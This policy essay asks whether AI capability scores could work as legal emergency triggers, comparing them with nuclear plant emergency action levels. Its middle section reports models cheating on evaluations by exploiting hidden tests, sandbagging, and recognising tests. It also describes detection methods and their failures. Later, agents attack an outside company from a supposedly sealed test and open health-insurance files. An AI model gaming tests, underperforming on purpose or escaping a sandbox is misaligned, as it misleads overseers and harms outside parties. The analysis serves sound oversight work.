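AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main series of cybersecurity results so that it can compare models over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports another reason, which is that success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon without the limit. Even with it, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time at the longest tasks. A low token limit can therefore keep scores within a test's measurable range for a little longer, which is useful for following a trend, but in a legal trigger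 it would hide the ability that the law was meant to detect.

### Adding a margin for elicitation

A regulator could keep the frozen test and lower the trigger to allow for better elicitation. If the limit is a time horizon of 24 hours and the best known methods give seven times the frozen result, the trigger would be about 3.4 hours. Dividing again by METR's statistical margin of 2.3 would lower it to 1.5 hours, which leading models passed long ago. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the sevenfold allowance would also go out of date.

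Small shortcomings also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if a tester makes nine choices and each preserves 95% of a model's performance, the final score is only 63% of what it could have been (0.95⁹). They caution that the calculation assumes the choices are independent, when a good choice in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere.

AISI is working on a more flexible rule, a "minimum informative budget", which would require testers to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. A law could then treat a low score as incomplete if scores were still rising with the budget. This seems better than a fixed margin, but a plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit, or a harness that handles long conversations badly, can also stop scores from rising.

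Nuclear plants use a quick standard monitor reading, but a dose assessment takes precedence over the monitor's listed value and can justify either a higher or a lower emergency class. An AI rule could similarly let a better assessment trigger a declaration, but not cancel one. If a model has genuinely passed the frozen test, the declaration should stand even if a second tester fails to get the same result, because that tester may have elicited less of the model's capability.

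### Comparing laboratories

Several laboratories can find out how much the tester matters by testing the same model. Government institutes have begun to work together on this. In July 2025, their international network published the results of its third joint exercise, which covered AI agents, meaning models that plan and use tools over many steps. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that participants from nine members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, wanted to align their methods for testing leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

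Aligning methods is an early step. Before a score could carry a legal duty, a regulator would also need to know how far laboratories still disagreed afterwards. Measurement scientists separate the variation within a laboratory from the variation between laboratories:

total spread = √(within² + between²)

Suppose that repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 12. The total standard deviation is then 13. If every laboratory did four times as many runs and averaged them, the 5 would fall to 2.5, but the total would still be about 12.3, because more runs reduce chance variation but barely affect differences in elicitation.

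A useful exercise would therefore have two rounds. In the first, each laboratory would test the model in its own way, and the spread in results would show how much the choice of tester mattered. In the second, all of them would use the same harness and budget, and any remaining spread would come from differences in software, grading or the instructions. Close agreement in the second round would show that the test was repeatable, but every laboratory could still be underestimating the model's capabilities by the same amount.

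Laboratories that measure the same radioactive sample can reasonably average their results, because each may be a little too high or too low. With AI capability scores, the laboratories that elicited the least of a model's ability would pull the average down. The highest score that another laboratory can reproduce, after checking for cheating and leaked answers, is a better estimate.

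## When the system under test affects its own score

A capable AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response, whereas the temperature of a reactor's coolant does not depend on whether operators will use the reading to classify an emergency.

A model can change its own score in three ways. It may exploit the scoring, for instance by finding the expected answer in the test's files, which makes the score too high. It may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the score too low. It may also behave differently because it recognises a test, perhaps by taking more care or by doing what it guesses the testers want, which can shift the score either way. A legal trigger based on the score could therefore produce a needless declaration or miss a necessary one.

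### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2025, METR warned that leading models were trying to cheat on its tasks and get impossibly high scores. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks partly because models could easily exploit them. Even so, in June 2026 it detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

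OpenAI gave METR access through an API, which lets outsiders run a model without holding a copy of it. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

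METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model Sol made intermediate submissions containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Meets a 16-hour trigger? |
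|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the result by only 42%. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 equals about 18 months of progress.

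A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in two and cheating in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard the cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. On METR's curve, with an invented slope of b = 0.6, those rates correspond to time horizons of about 10, 36 and 79 hours. The estimates for Sol were even further apart, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

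METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, because the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Each estimate also relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly and that the reviewers caught every case. Counting it as success assumes that finding a bug is equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it may have cheated mostly on the ones it found hardest.

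The rate of cheating can also depend on the tester. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect it. Better elicitation may increase cheating, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited their tasks slightly more often with more reasoning effort, although the size of the effect varied greatly between models.

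METR still reached a judgment about Sol, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This was probably sensible, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model has jumped well ahead of it, which is the case that matters most for a trigger.

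### Applying a 16-hour trigger

If a law had required a declaration at 16 hours, a single scoring decision would have determined whether OpenAI had to make it. Both published confidence intervals include 16 hours, so they wouldn't have settled the question. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the measure's main authors had already warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

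If the law specified METR's standard method in advance, a model that was able to do 16-hour tasks but often cheated on them could stay below the trigger, because every detected cheating attempt lowers the score under that method. If the law counted cheating as success instead, a company could have to declare an emergency over an ordinary model because of a few badly written tasks.

Sol would clearly have crossed a lower trigger, such as 7 hours, because all three of its estimates are above that, but older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed it too.

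### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Twelve models classified 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best.

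Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while it was doing the task.

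Testers can instead look for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report on the model) recorded a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

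A model that rarely mentions tests may still recognise them. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI cautions in its system card that Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or have recognised them without revealing it.

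The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about testing, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites research showing that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

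That second finding is mildly encouraging for time horizons, which measure capability. But a legal trigger would attach serious consequences to a capability score, and a model with that information might behave more as it would on a safety test.

A model that tries to game a test can also misjudge it. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol tried to work out what the testers were measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of the relevant samples. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to the score, because a model that guesses wrong may push its score in the wrong direction.

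### Statistical tests for sandbagging

Sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below the model's true ability, which, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, may be unknown.

One statistical test avoids this problem by checking for scores well below what guessing would produce. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows it from neuropsychologists, who use it to detect people faking an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

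The test can't detect more moderate underperformance. A model that could answer 80 questions correctly but answered only 50 would still score far above chance. In the study, small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method would also be of little use for testing automated research, because the chance of completing a long programming task by guessing is almost zero and a score can't fall meaningfully below that.

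Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, developed a test that uses a sequence of scores. They simulated an agent that benefits from dangerous actions. Evaluators shut it down if its total danger score over 50 tasks reaches a threshold, and otherwise let it act freely afterwards. The test compares two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(scores if the agent is weak) / P(scores if it is sandbagging)

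A high ratio is evidence that the agent is genuinely weak. With a lenient threshold, the test distinguished the two cases almost perfectly. With a threshold one fifth as high, the test was almost useless when the agent could expect enough freedom afterwards. This is probably because an agent staying within the strict threshold can give only one or two dangerous responses, so its scores look much like those of a weak agent.

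Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the threshold is. A government would find that difficult, because laws are public and later models may learn about them in training. The test also needs the exact probability of each score under both explanations, which is available in a simulation but not for a real model. And a capable model could adapt its behaviour to the test.

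### Comparing results across conditions

Testers can also change something that shouldn't affect an honest model's answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions. A model that is trying to answer correctly should still choose the right answer in its new position. When researchers told Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to underperform, it chose two positions for about 58% of its answers. This check needs only the model's responses, but it is limited to multiple-choice tests and to models that underperform in this way.

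In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding trial with researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform under certain conditions. It gave some of the models odd but harmless behaviours to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to find the sandbagging models.

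The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three honest models and concluded that the only model fit for release was one of the two sandbagging models. The team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different instructions to see whether performance improved. But new instructions often improved the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones, and the team found no principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

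The red team had tried to defeat these methods, so a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. Ten models across two games are also too few to estimate an error rate. But a legal trigger should withstand someone who deliberately trains a model to underperform, and these methods could not.

### Changing the model itself

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Such changes should gradually make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model they may disrupt the underperformance first, so that the score rises before it falls. The researchers measured

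improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for those that were. In one case, nobody had told the model to underperform, but it had read a note that a high score would prevent its deployment. Noise raised its accuracy on 30 mathematics problems from about 67% to 100%.

Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried a version of this method on their two sandbagging models after the game. The average ratio was about 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 where they did not. A cut-off of 1.16 would have separated every case in the first study but missed the average case of underperformance in the second. Tice and colleagues caution that noise may be less effective on difficult tasks, where it could disrupt the ability being measured as quickly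 as it disrupts the sandbagging.

Cost need not rule out adding noise to a model's weights. Tice and colleagues used five sets of noise at 101 strengths each, for 505 runs. At $10 per attempt, about what AISI paid for its cybersecurity runs, trying each of METR's 228 tasks once at all 505 settings would cost about $1.15 million. Access would probably be a greater obstacle, because an evaluator using an API, as METR did with Sol, can't add noise to the weights.

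Testers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns associated with deception. In the auditing game, a probe correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but other models' odd habits also triggered probes, and the blue team didn't trust the results enough to use them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work showing that probes vary between models and don't generalise well across types of deception.

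The most successful method in the game was further training. In a second phase, the blue team could train a model on a single correct solution to a test task. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that this training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had underperformed. Some honest models also improved, by about 10 percentage points in one case, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

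That matters less for a trigger, which only needs to establish what a model can do. Testers could train every model this way and use the higher score, without deciding whether the original underperformance was deliberate. They would have to check that the training hadn't just taught the model the answer. In one test, models scored almost 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, and they could win by copying the moves in the example.

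Training would be harder to apply to automated research. A month-long project may have no correct solution to copy, and training on shorter tasks may not help if the model underperforms only on longer ones. In the game, training one of the sandbagging models on other tasks did not improve its performance on the task it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag to pursue their own goals may resist training more than the models built for the game.

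### What a spoiled score would justify

A supporter of AI triggers could argue that a score spoiled by cheating is still useful evidence. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some skill, and a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break the rules of a company whose research it is helping to automate. Sol's behaviour outside METR's tests supports this. Transformer reports that when OpenAI ran Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 cases, far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

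This evidence would justify refusing to accept the low estimate as proof that Sol was below a 16-hour threshold, repairing the tasks and retesting the model, and supervising its work more closely in the meantime. It wouldn't justify declaring that Sol had passed the threshold, because a weaker model could also exploit a badly designed test, and the number of times a model cheats doesn't show how long a task it can complete.

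It might also justify a lower class of declaration, like the Unusual Event that a nuclear plant declares for a security threat. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a similar lower level, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while its red zone calls for suspending development or deployment. It tests for sandbagging and other forms of deception separately from research ability, and it placed certain reasoning models in the yellow zone for these risks.

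A duty based on the number of detected cheating attempts would give companies a reason to train away the visible signs of cheating. METR was partly reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, which could have taught Sol to hide its intentions. It also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Basing the duty on the lack of a reliable score would be safer, and a company could remedy that lack by helping to produce a better test.

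## Continuous monitoring, delay and lost readings

Instruments at nuclear plants measure continuously, and the rules for acting on their readings give operators very little time to respond. Other rules build on these to cover instruments that stop giving readings, and some of those rules require an emergency declaration. AI developers test a model only occasionally, and a thorough evaluation can take weeks.

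### When the 15 minutes start

Federal rules require a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that it has exceeded an EAL. The limit doesn't include any delay before those indications appear, so if a pipe breaks at 10:00 and the first sign of it reaches the control room at 10:20, the plant has until 10:35.

NEI's Draft G defines an operator for this purpose as anyone on the plant's staff with the training and experience to judge whether an indication is valid and compare it with the EALs. The 15-minute clock starts when the information is available to such a person, so overlooking an alarm doesn't extend the deadline. The 15 minutes are a maximum, and the declaration has to follow as soon as possible once the Shift Manager knows which class applies.

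Many EALs require a condition to last for a stated period, and the declaration clock starts at the same time as that period. Operators shouldn't wait for the full period if the condition will clearly outlast it. Suppose a plant running at power loses all AC power at 10:00. The threshold for a Site Area Emergency is 15 minutes without AC power. If the crew learns at 10:05 that repairs will take hours, the Shift Manager should declare the emergency then.

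The table shows how this works for four thresholds, with invented times.

| Threshold | Condition begins | 15-minute clock starts | Declaration due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff evacuate the control room and transfer control of the plant elsewhere | 10:00 | 10:00 | By 10:15 |
| No AC power for 15 minutes | 10:00 | 10:00 | At 10:15, or earlier if the outage will clearly last |
| Spent fuel pool below a set level for 60 minutes | 10:00 | 10:00 | At 11:00, or earlier if staff clearly can't restore the level |
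| Coolant sample shows damaged fuel cladding, with a three-hour analysis | 10:00 | 13:00 | By 13:15 |

The clock starts later for the coolant sample because there must be a result before anyone can compare it with a threshold. NEI recognises that sampling highly radioactive coolant could take several hours, and keeps the sample only as a backup to faster indications. An instrument outside the control room normally has to support a declaration within 15 minutes of the event. A plant may propose a slower instrument, but the NRC reviews the proposal, and the basis document should give the expected time to get a reading.

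An AI evaluation would fall into the same category as the coolant sample. A company could spend six weeks on a test and still meet a 15-minute rule if it declared within 15 minutes of getting the result. A law would therefore also have to limit how long a test may take and specify how often a company must run one.

NRC rules require a plant to be able to notify state and local agencies within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and those agencies must be able to decide promptly whether to alert the public. People outside the plant should therefore know within half an hour of the first clear indication. Losing every means of reaching those agencies is an Unusual Event in itself. In Draft G, an electronic message counts as a means of notification only if the plant can confirm that someone at the other end has seen it.

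Sometimes a plant discovers that it met a threshold earlier without anyone noticing. If the condition has ended, NEI says no declaration is necessary, but the plant should report the event to the NRC within one hour of discovering it and notify state and local agencies.

### Checking a reading in time

Operators have to validate a reading quickly enough to still declare an emergency on time. In a channel check, they compare an instrument with others that measure the same quantity. If three pressure channels show 100, 101 and 140, the third is probably faulty. They can also check a related quantity, since a real leak should lower the water level in one place and raise it in another, or send someone to look at the equipment.

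Redundant instruments help most when they fail for different reasons. Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with a simple formula:

chance that both instruments are wrong = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one instrument gives a false reading, and β is the share of its faults that also affect the other instrument. If p is 1% and the faults are independent, both instruments are wrong 0.01% of the time. If β is 10% because of a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, or about 11 times as often.

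Running an AI test a second time is a weak check by this standard, because both runs use the same faulty tasks and harness. A second set of tasks from a different team would be better. Watching what the model does in real work would be the closest equivalent to sending someone to look, although it is slower and harder to score.

### When operators cannot get a reading

Under Revision 6, an operating plant that lost certain control-room indications for 15 minutes had to declare an Unusual Event. NEI deleted this threshold in Revision 7 because plants can handle the fault with ordinary procedures. A plant must still declare an Alert for an "UNPLANNED loss of Control Room indications for 15 minutes or longer" during a significant transient, meaning a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) or the start of emergency core cooling.

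The Alert depends on whether operators can still determine a few essential values. For a pressurised water reactor, these are reactor power, coolant level, core temperature, and the water levels and feedwater flow in the steam generators. Losing one display doesn't count if another source in the control room shows the same value. In Draft G, NEI explains that operators would struggle to work out in time whether they had lost a specific percentage of their indications, but they can easily tell whether they know the reactor's power.

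Revision 6 listed three other transients for this Alert, including a sudden large drop in electrical load. NEI removed them partly because the risk was too low and partly because it could be hard to tell when one had started. Operators would often have had to search computer logs or recorder charts, which would probably have taken too long for them to declare the Alert on time.

Other rules apply to missing water-level readings and to plants that are already shut down. The table's class for the boiling water reactor is inferred from the barrier rules.

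| State of the plant | What operators can't determine | What else is necessary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | At least one essential value, for 15 minutes | A reactor trip or the start of emergency cooling | Alert |
| Hot boiling water reactor | Water level in the reactor vessel | Nothing | Site Area Emergency |
| Cold | All readings of coolant temperature and level, for 15 minutes | Nothing | Unusual Event |
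| Cold | Water level, for 30 minutes | Evidence of a leak | Alert |
| Cold | Water level, for 30 minutes | Evidence that the core is uncovered | Site Area Emergency |
| Any | Readings from radiation monitors | A serious effect on the plant's ability to assess emergencies | Report to the NRC, but no declaration |

The second row is the most cautious. If operators of a boiling water reactor can't determine the water level, the barrier table treats this as if they couldn't keep the level above the top of the fuel, which counts as a loss of the coolant barrier and a potential loss of the cladding. Because two barriers are affected, this is a Site Area Emergency even if the fuel is actually under water. This is probably because uncovered fuel overheats quickly, so operators can't safely wait to find out whether it is covered.

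In Revision 7, NEI had cold plants declare an Alert after 30 minutes without a level reading instead of 15, because 15 minutes wasn't long enough to indicate a substantial loss of safety. A shut-down plant has plenty of water and many staff on site around the clock.

The loss of radiation monitors is treated most mildly, even though several thresholds depend on them. NEI reasons in Draft G that losing their data doesn't by itself lead to anything worse, and that a report to the NRC will ensure that the plant finds a substitute and repairs the monitors. The same applies to a loss of alarms, which operators can make up for by watching the control boards more closely and sending people round the plant more often.

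### Failures at Prairie Island and Fukushima

The mild approach to radiation monitors works only if someone notices when a monitor fails and fixes it. The NRC issued a finding against Prairie Island, one of the plants that had set thresholds above the range of their monitors, because a high-range radiation monitor there was inoperable from July 2011 to May 2012. For about ten months, no release could have met a threshold that depended on that monitor, so the plant would have had to classify an accident by other means, such as a dose assessment, a field survey or the state of the barriers.

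When a monitor gives no reading, operators have a chance to notice that something is wrong, but a false reading can reassure them. At Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to most of the instruments. When workers got the water-level gauge running again that evening, it showed water above the top of the fuel. Later analyses concluded that the fuel was already uncovered and melting.

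The gauge compared the weight of the water in the reactor with the weight of a reference column of water outside it, which was supposed to stay full. In the accident, heat boiled away some of the water in the column, making it lighter, so the gauge showed more water in the reactor than there was. Each metre lost from the column would have made the level read roughly a metre too high. A second gauge of the same design, exposed to the same heat, would also have read too high.

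Workers recalibrated the gauge in May 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, then reported that the water was more than five metres below the top of the fuel, which is only about four metres long.

US regulators responded with new requirements for spent fuel pools. The pools at Fukushima had kept enough water to prevent fuel damage, but the NRC concluded that officials need reliable water-level readings to decide where to send people and equipment. According to NEI, each pool must have a main and a backup level instrument. Each instrument must have independent power and a connection for power from another source, and staff must be able to reach the display after a severe accident. Three EALs now use these readings.

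Requirements like these reduce but do not eliminate the chance of another Fukushima, because engineers can only protect an instrument against conditions they have thought of. Similarly, AI evaluations may work well on ordinary models but fail on the first model that can deceive its evaluators, which is the model the trigger is meant to detect.

### When developers test their models

Developers mostly test for dangerous capabilities shortly before releasing a model. They may also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and some have committed to a testing schedule.

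Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment when a model had used four times as much effective computing power as the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had built up. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies on Risk Reports, which it committed to publishing every three to six months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models intended for release and significant changes to how people can use an existing model. It also covers agents that only the company uses, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also applies its safety reviews to large-scale internal use where the concern is automated AI research. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so what OpenAI's framework covers may change.

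California's AI transparency law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable interval. But the law leaves the assessments themselves to the developer, and a quarterly summary can describe tests that are already several months old.

Much can change between these assessments. Employees may use a model for months before its release, including to build its successor. A model in training may be weeks past its last tested checkpoint. Even a finished model can become more capable when someone gives it a better harness, as Astra did in ARC Prize's games. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and a rise that fast could happen between two half-yearly assessments.

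The cost of these gaps depends on how fast models improve:

growth before the next result = 2^((interval between tests + time to get a result) / doubling time)

Suppose a company tests every three months and needs three weeks to produce a result. Just before a new result arrives, the previous one describes a model from about 3.7 months earlier. If time horizons double every four months, they will have grown by a factor of 1.9. With a test every six months, the factor is about 3.2.

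METR's statistical margin for Claude Opus 4.5 was a factor of 2.3, and capability could grow by more than that between six-monthly evaluations. Three months of growth would fit within the margin, but the margin was supposed to cover measurement error. A regulator who wanted to allow for both measurement error and three months of growth would have to multiply the two factors, giving about 4.4. A 24-hour limit would then require a trigger at about 5.5 hours, well below what leading models had already reached by early 2026.

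Google DeepMind's framework includes a qualitative version of this idea. The company sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests to flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. The approach is sound, but it relies on a forecast of how much a model will improve between rounds, and one new training method could make that forecast wrong.

It would be unreasonable to require companies to measure a model's capabilities every 15 minutes. A reactor can go from normal operation to an emergency in that time, but a finished model on the same harness is about as capable from one day to the next. It makes more sense to test a model whenever it changes substantially. However, what a model does with its capabilities can change within minutes, and in that respect it is much more like a reactor.

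### Delays in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills that was meant to be isolated from outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried it out.

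Another OpenAI agent opened files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI did.

Nearly all of the Hugging Face delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. The nuclear time limit doesn't cover that period unless the indications were already available to someone qualified to interpret them. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the test. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer would need about 390 hours to read them. Under a law copied from the nuclear rule, a court could conclude either that the evidence was available from the first day or that it was practically unavailable.

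Reactor operators rarely face this question because alarms alert them to important readings. An AI law with a short reporting deadline would also need to require automatic alarms, for example when an agent in a sealed test connects to an outside computer. Otherwise, a company could meet the deadline by not checking for such events.

The Medicare case also involved a delay after discovery, which a deadline can limit directly. Under the nuclear rule for events discovered afterwards, the report would have been due within an hour. Investigators may reasonably need longer than that to work out whose files an agent opened, but a first notice doesn't have to include every detail. California gives developers 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods are much longer than the nuclear limit. Whether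 incidents like these should trigger a declaration is a separate question.

The nuclear rule also assumes that the danger has passed by the time someone discovers it. A radioactive release ends when someone closes a valve, but the model that attacked Hugging Face still had the same abilities on 20 July. A late discovery could therefore justify declaring an emergency for an AI model when a nuclear plant would only have to file a report.

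Both cases involve OpenAI, and outsiders know about them because the company or the affected organisations disclosed them, so they can't show how long detection usually takes. Prairie Island's monitor was out of order for ten months, much longer than either delay. But the plant had other working instruments during that time, and no accident occurred that the monitor would have needed to detect.

### When a company "cannot rule out" a capability

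AI developers have an informal rule for missing readings. If their tests can't show that a model is below a threshold, they may treat it as if it were above it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution.

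On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Roughly, this level means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days after that statement, it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release on 3 September.

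Judging by OpenAI's own later assessment, the precaution was justified. If the company had waited for confirmation, its staff could have spent those 25 days working with a Critical model under weaker controls. This is weak evidence of how often such precautions are right, because it is a single case and the same company made both judgments.

This practice seems to conflict with NEI's insistence on valid indications, which should leave no doubt that the instrument is working, because "cannot rule out" expresses doubt. A plant that declared a General Emergency because it couldn't rule one out would sometimes evacuate thousands of people over a faulty monitor.

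A boiling water reactor enters a Site Area Emergency when nobody can determine its water level. Operators have to verify that the reading is really missing by checking every source they have. The nuclear rules accept a missing reading as grounds for a declaration, but only for quantities named in advance and, in most cases, only with a time limit or some other evidence of trouble.

How much doubt should be enough also depends on the consequences. If a needless declaration costs F and a missed one costs M, declaring is the cheaper choice on average when

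chance that the model is over the threshold > F / (F + M)

A chance of about 5% would justify declaring if missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 50% if the two were equally bad. OpenAI's first step was to pause some internal work, which does little harm compared with the misuse of a model that can break into well-defended systems, so acting on a modest probability was reasonable.

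"Cannot rule out" has a serious weakness as a legal standard because it depends on how good the tests are. METR's suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so on its own it can't rule out that a model at that ceiling has a time horizon of a month. If a law treated that as grounds for a declaration, every leading model might have to stay in an emergency class until someone built a better suite. If the law instead let each company decide what it could rule out, a company under commercial pressure could justify its decision with a weak test.

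When a cold reactor has had no water level reading for 30 minutes, the rules call for an Alert only if there is also evidence of a leak. This suggests a workable compromise for AI, though applying it to AI is an inference. An AI law could similarly combine the lack of a valid score with an observable change, such as a new model trained with far more computing power than the last one tested. If the company had no valid result within a fixed number of days after that change, it would have to declare the lower of two emergency classes and maintain that declaration until it produced a valid result.

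Some of these declarations would turn out to be unnecessary. In the nuclear scheme, a plant can lower or end an emergency class once the condition no longer exists, and it may later retract its notification. NEI advises judging the original decision by the information operators had at the time. AI developers would need the same assurance, because a company that expected to be punished for every false alarm would have a strong reason to claim it could rule out the danger.

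## Who controls the indicator and checks it

A nuclear plant's owner buys the instruments, calibrates them, writes the site's emergency thresholds and makes the declaration. An AI developer has much the same control over its own tests and thresholds. The difference is that the NRC limits how a plant may change its thresholds and sends inspectors to check.

### Permission to change a threshold

Section 50.54(q) of the NRC's regulations lets a plant change its emergency plan without prior NRC approval if the change causes no "reduction in effectiveness". Such a reduction is a loss of the plant's capability to perform an emergency planning function. NRC slides define this function as a capability or resource needed to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency.

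A plant that replaces a stack monitor and recalculates the threshold for the same offsite dose could probably do so without the NRC's prior approval. If it wanted to drop the monitor and rely on a laboratory sample that takes three hours, it would need approval first, because it would be slower to recognise an emergency. NRC (2009) told plants to submit such changes as licence amendment applications. Replacing a whole EAL scheme always needs prior approval.

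A plant that makes a change on its own authority has to send the NRC a report within 30 days, with a summary of its analysis. The plant's reviewers must compare each change with the last plan the NRC approved, which prevents gradual drift. If a plant raised a threshold by 10% a year for seven years and compared each figure only with the previous one, every step might look minor, but the threshold would end up almost twice the approved one.

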